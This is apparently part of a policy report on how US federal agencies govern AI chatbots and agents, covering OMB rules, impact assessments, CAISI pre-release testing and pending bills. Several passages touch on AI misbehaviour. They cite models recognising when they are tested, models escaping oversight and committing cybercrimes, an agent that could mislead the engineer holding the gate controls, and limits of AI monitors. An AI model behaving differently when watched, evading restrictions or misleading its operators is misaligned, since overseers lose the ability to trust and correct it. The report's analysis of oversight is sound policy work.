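The minimum practices apply to individual use cases. An agency can usually identify the use case for a face-matching tool before it signs the contract, but employees decide what to use a chatbot for as they go. Suppose 10,000 employees each use a chatbot for five purposes, and one purpose in a thousand is high-impact. The agency then needs a separate impact assessment for each of 50 high-impact uses, but it has no list of them.

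The inventory does little to reveal high-impact uses of common commercial tools, because OMB lets agencies report these tools as a group unless someone notices such a use. At Veterans Affairs, the inspector general learned how clinicians were using the chat tools by reading prompts that staff had shared.

Reading a sample of prompts takes few resources, and any agency that keeps its prompts could copy the method. The National Archives has advised agencies that staff who use AI for "personal convenience" do not have to follow record-keeping rules, as Will (2026) reported in *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*. An engineer who asks a chatbot to summarise an inspection report might well consider that a convenience. If the summary leaves out a crack, investigators may later have no prompt or answer to examine.

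The Federation of American Scientists found that agencies and vendors struggle to work out at what stage of a purchase to do the risk and impact assessments. A chatbot makes this harder because the agency buys it once, but employees keep finding new uses for years.

There is still reason to regulate uses, because the same model can be harmless when it tidies the minutes of a meeting and dangerous when it drafts a patient's record. An assessment of the product alone would be too strict for the first use or too lax for the second. Agencies could set limits on the product and assess the risky uses separately. The National Nuclear Security Administration has taken a step in this direction by allowing only specific models, which it monitors continuously (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*).

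### Actions made of many small steps

AI agents fit the coverage test better than chatbots in one respect. The test covers actions as well as decisions, and when an agent acts by itself, the agency cannot attribute the action to an official's judgment.

Agents pose a difficulty because their work comes in small steps. Suppose the agency at the dam lets an agent plan maintenance. The agent reads the sensor data, closes an old alarm as a duplicate, moves an inspection back a week because the crew is short, and orders a part that will take two weeks to arrive. None of these steps looks like a decision about public safety, but together they could leave a leaking section unvisited for most of a month.

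The 2025 memo does not specify whether an official should judge each step or the whole job. If officials judge each step separately, the minimum practices could fail to apply to the agent at all. The functional test that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) developed for hiring is better because it is based on what supplied the justification. Under that test, if nobody else decided that the section could wait, the agent made the decision. However, other agencies do not have to use OPM's test.

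Errors also accumulate across small steps. If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time and a job takes 50 steps, it will complete about 60 percent of jobs without a mistake (0.99^50), assuming that errors are independent and the agent does not correct them. An agency that tested the steps separately would see a 1 percent error rate and might approve a system that makes a mistake in about two out of five jobs.

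A simpler trigger would be what the agent has permission to change. An auditor can read those permissions in the agent's access settings, whereas "principal basis" depends on how an official describes the work. Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, wants agents to have "minimal privileges, minimal role", Will reported. If the maintenance agent has no access to the gate controls, it cannot open the gates. It could still mislead the engineer who can open them, so permissions would have to supplement the present test rather than replace it.

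### Tests that stop being a guide

A test before deployment is useful only if the system behaves the same way afterwards. Vendors often update general-purpose models, and an agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions, its tools and the data it can reach. The 2025 memo's definition of a significant modification is broad enough to cover changes to any of these. An agency that followed it strictly might have to retest an agent every few weeks.

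Recent models also increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra recorded more signs of this than before. Federal testers have not had to worry about this with older tools such as the suicide-risk model at Veterans Affairs, which gives the same patient record the same score whether or not anyone is running a test.

OMB has tried to get more evidence from vendors. Its December 2025 memo on buying large language models directs agencies to obtain model and system cards, in which developers describe how they trained a model and reduced its risks, and how it scored on tests of accuracy and bias. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their policies, and the memo expires after two years unless OMB extends it, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*. Models under a free open-source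 licence are exempt, although a footnote in OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) advises agencies to check them against the 2025 memo before use. The cards help an agency choose between models, but they cannot show how well a model will plan inspections at a particular dam.

A more promising effort began in March 2026, when GSA signed an agreement with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests advanced models. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) describes planned guidelines for assessing systems before deployment and planned tools for agencies to measure how those systems then perform in their own work, but gives no dates for either.

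Measuring models in daily work matters more as they get better at detecting tests. When staff check a random sample of finished jobs, there is no separate test for the model to recognise. Such a sample will find common mistakes but will probably miss a failure that happens once in 100,000 jobs. For failures that could kill someone, limiting what the model can access protects people better than any sample an agency could realistically check.

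### More outputs than people can review

Federal officials disagree publicly about whether agencies can keep a human in the loop. Rojas called it "untenable" because the Agriculture Department no longer has the staff or contract support for it. He would let AI agents run without a person only on well-analysed networks, with continuous monitoring and a good risk management framework. At the same event, Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection argued for keeping people in the loop. He compared careless use of AI to giving a child a gun, and said that whoever does so remains responsible for the consequences.

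Immigration enforcement already involves more data than people could review item by item. Mackler writes that ICE has access to a platform that can analyse more than 8 billion social media posts a day, and that it plans to have nearly 30 contractors monitor social media for leads. The software selects posts for the contractors, so they can catch a post that it wrongly selected but have little chance of finding one that it missed. ICE has also hired 13 companies to locate people using AI, and each may receive up to 50,000 cases a month, for a total of up to 650,000.

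OMB's 2024 memo called for a list of actions that AI could not take without additional human oversight. OMB dropped the list in 2025, but it would work well for agents. If an agent took 2,000 actions a day, a person who spent 30 seconds reviewing each would need nearly 17 hours. If only 2 percent of the actions could do serious or permanent harm, that person could spend five minutes on each of those 40 and finish in under three and a half hours. The agency would still have to classify the actions correctly, and a harmful action can look routine, as in the case of the maintenance agent.

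An agency can stop a chatbot by closing the window, but an agent that stops while rescheduling an inspection may have cancelled the old one without booking the new one. Its fail-safe also has to restore the earlier schedule, or at least alert someone that the rescheduling is incomplete.

Appeals depend less on how capable the AI is, but if a decision took 50 steps, the reviewer will need a log of those steps to find the faulty one.

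### Testing the model before release

The alternative to regulating uses is to test the model itself before its developer releases it. The federal government has been building a way to do this, separate from the minimum practices.

CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can test for capabilities the safeguards would hide. Few agencies could get this kind of access through an ordinary contract.

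On June 2, Trump signed an executive order that added a voluntary framework for the most capable models. It calls for the National Security Agency to administer classified tests of their cyber abilities, according to Ropes & Gray (2026). Participating companies give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) emphasises that the order rules out any mandatory licence. In May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) had reported a plan for the Pentagon to safety-test models before federal, state and local governments deployed them. That plan would have linked model testing directly to government use, but the White House did not list it among the order's provisions.

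The administration finished the framework by its August deadline and kept it confidential. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the threshold that decides which models the framework covers is also classified. Fortune (2026) quoted a post in which Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules". According to Semafor, companies worried that firms that had not been briefed would not volunteer for a process they knew little about. There are good reasons to keep the details of a cyberattack test secret, but the case for keeping the conditions for taking part secret is less clear.

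Secrecy also limits how much the tests help agencies. An official writing an impact assessment for a chatbot may not be cleared to read the government's own findings about the model behind it.

By December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals that would put model testing on a legal footing. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared them:

| | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
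|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Senator Schiff | Representative Trahan |
| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Main requirement | Models must meet safety standards that the government sets | Developers need approval before release | Evaluation, without binding federal safety standards |
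| Can the government block a dangerous model? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act published an outline of it on November 19 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The Act is the only one of the three proposals with formal support from both parties. The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bipartisan bill, H.R. 9925, with provisions on model cards, independent audits and incident reports (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Its original Republican lead, Jay Obernolte, has not formally joined the revised version.

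All three proposals regulate the companies that develop models, so none would replace the minimum practices for agencies. The two approaches find different problems:

| Problem | Would a test of the model find it? | Would the minimum practices find it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model can break into computer systems | Probably, since the federal tests measure this | Probably not, because an agency tests the job it has in mind |
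| The model causes harm inside the developer's company before release | Only if testing comes before internal use, as in the SAFE AI Act | No |
| One flaw affects every agency that uses the model | Possibly, and one test would serve them all | Only if agencies compare their results |
| Leak-detection software has no data from a flood | No | Yes, if the impact assessment is honest |
| Clinicians accept drafts without checking them | No | Yes, if the agency measures how often |
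| A face search works at a border desk but not on the street | No | Yes, if the agency tests it on the street |

Most of the systems that have caused trouble so far, such as the Hurricane Score and Mobile Fortify, are specialised products that tests of frontier models would not have covered. The case for model testing is stronger where many agencies share one model, because a bad update to a popular chatbot could reach dozens of agencies overnight, whereas a fault in the Hurricane Score stayed inside one ICE program.

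### Lessons the federal record supports

The record is clearest on **triggers**. When the people who want a system also decide whether the rules cover it, they leave out some borderline systems, as happened with the clinical chat tools at Veterans Affairs. Whether a rule covers more capable AI should depend on facts that someone else can check, such as an agent's permissions or a model's score on a fixed test. The June framework partly meets this standard because a government agency runs the benchmarks, but outsiders cannot check the classified threshold.

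The experience of agencies, including ICE with Mobile Fortify, also shows that a duty to test achieves little without a standard of evidence. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked Senate leaders to let the government set binding safety standards for advanced AI and to make independent audits mandatory. The federal record supports both requests, but only if the standards specify results. OMB's practices were also binding, yet an agency could report that it had followed them just by ticking a box in the inventory.

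Independent reviewers found many of the most serious gaps, including the unlisted AI at the Small Business Administration and the tax agency. However, Homeland Security's own AI office caught the neglected bias testing of the Hurricane Score, and that office had authority over ICE and a deadline to enforce. A reviewer needs at least independence or authority, and a colleague whose comments the project's owner can ignore has neither.

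The White House's AI task force has told leading developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026, Hashim and colleagues report. If developers choose and pay these auditors, they will have some of the same influence over the result that agencies have when they use an internal reviewer. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that the government could do the work itself because there are only about five leading laboratories, and that it might do so faster and more independently. The institute also warned that pre-release testing constrains developers only as far as CAISI's capacity allows. OMB's experience with the incomplete inventory supports this.

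There is little sign of OMB's stop-use rule in the public record, and agencies will find the rule harder to follow where the old process no longer exists. At the dam, the agency can switch off the software as long as its engineers still know how to inspect the whole embankment on foot. An agency that adopts AI agents because it has lost its staff, as Rojas describes, may have nobody left to take the work back. Before such an agency comes to depend on the agents, it should have to show how it would manage without them.

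ICE launched Mobile Fortify during the year OMB gave agencies to prepare, which shows that agencies should get time to bring existing systems into compliance, but not new ones. The SAFE AI Act carries a similar risk, since most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. The bill reduces that risk by giving the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately. It could also apply its main requirements at once to any model a company starts training after the law passes.

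The remaining question is who may stop a system. CAISI has a double role much like the Chief AI Officer's, because it evaluates models for danger and is also industry's main contact in the government. Requiring two signatures, as the Labor Department does, is a workable answer before launch, but agents also need someone who can stop them within minutes. A termination order from a governance board, as at GSA, is reasonable for a résumé screener, but if an agent is sending wrong payments, the employee on duty should be able to cut off its access first and explain afterwards.

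### Do lessons from small tools transfer?

There is a serious case that the minimum practices do not carry over to more capable AI. Most of the federal record concerns small predictive tools, which give wrong answers at a rate an agency can estimate from a few hundred cases. The letter to the Senate cites a different kind of failure, in which models escaped human oversight and committed cybercrimes. A low error rate on routine work is very weak evidence about whether an agent will try to get around a restriction.

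The institutions also differ. OMB had to supervise thousands of uses in agencies that were short of specialists. A regulator of frontier models would deal with a handful of companies that employ many of the best engineers, so poor staffing would be a weaker excuse for a missing test. Faults may also need to be found sooner. An inspector general who finds a faulty hiring tool after a year can still help the next applicants, but a year may be far too late to find a fault in a model that can attack a power grid.

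More capable AI could also make oversight easier. According to FedScoop, OMB official Eric Ueland has suggested that AI could check executive orders, OMB memos and other policy documents for consistency with the President's direction. The same technology could read every step in an agent's log without tiring, which no human reviewer has time to do. The reviewing model might miss the same problems as the agent, particularly if both come from the same company.

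These objections are strongest against the technical lessons, because sample sizes, yearly reviews and comparisons between groups were designed for tools that stay the same and do not respond to being watched. The objections are weaker against the lessons about people. An official who wants a system has the same reason to describe it as mere advice whether it is a regression model or an agent, and a company with billions of dollars invested in a model has an even stronger reason to do so. The evidence that outside reviewers find what insiders miss comes from several agencies and several kinds of AI, including chatbots.

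The record lacks a well-documented agent that has been through all seven practices. An agency could document one at little risk by giving it a modest job. For example, the maintenance agent at the dam could propose inspection schedules for a year while the engineers kept to their weekly walks, and the agency could publish how often the engineers had to overrule it.
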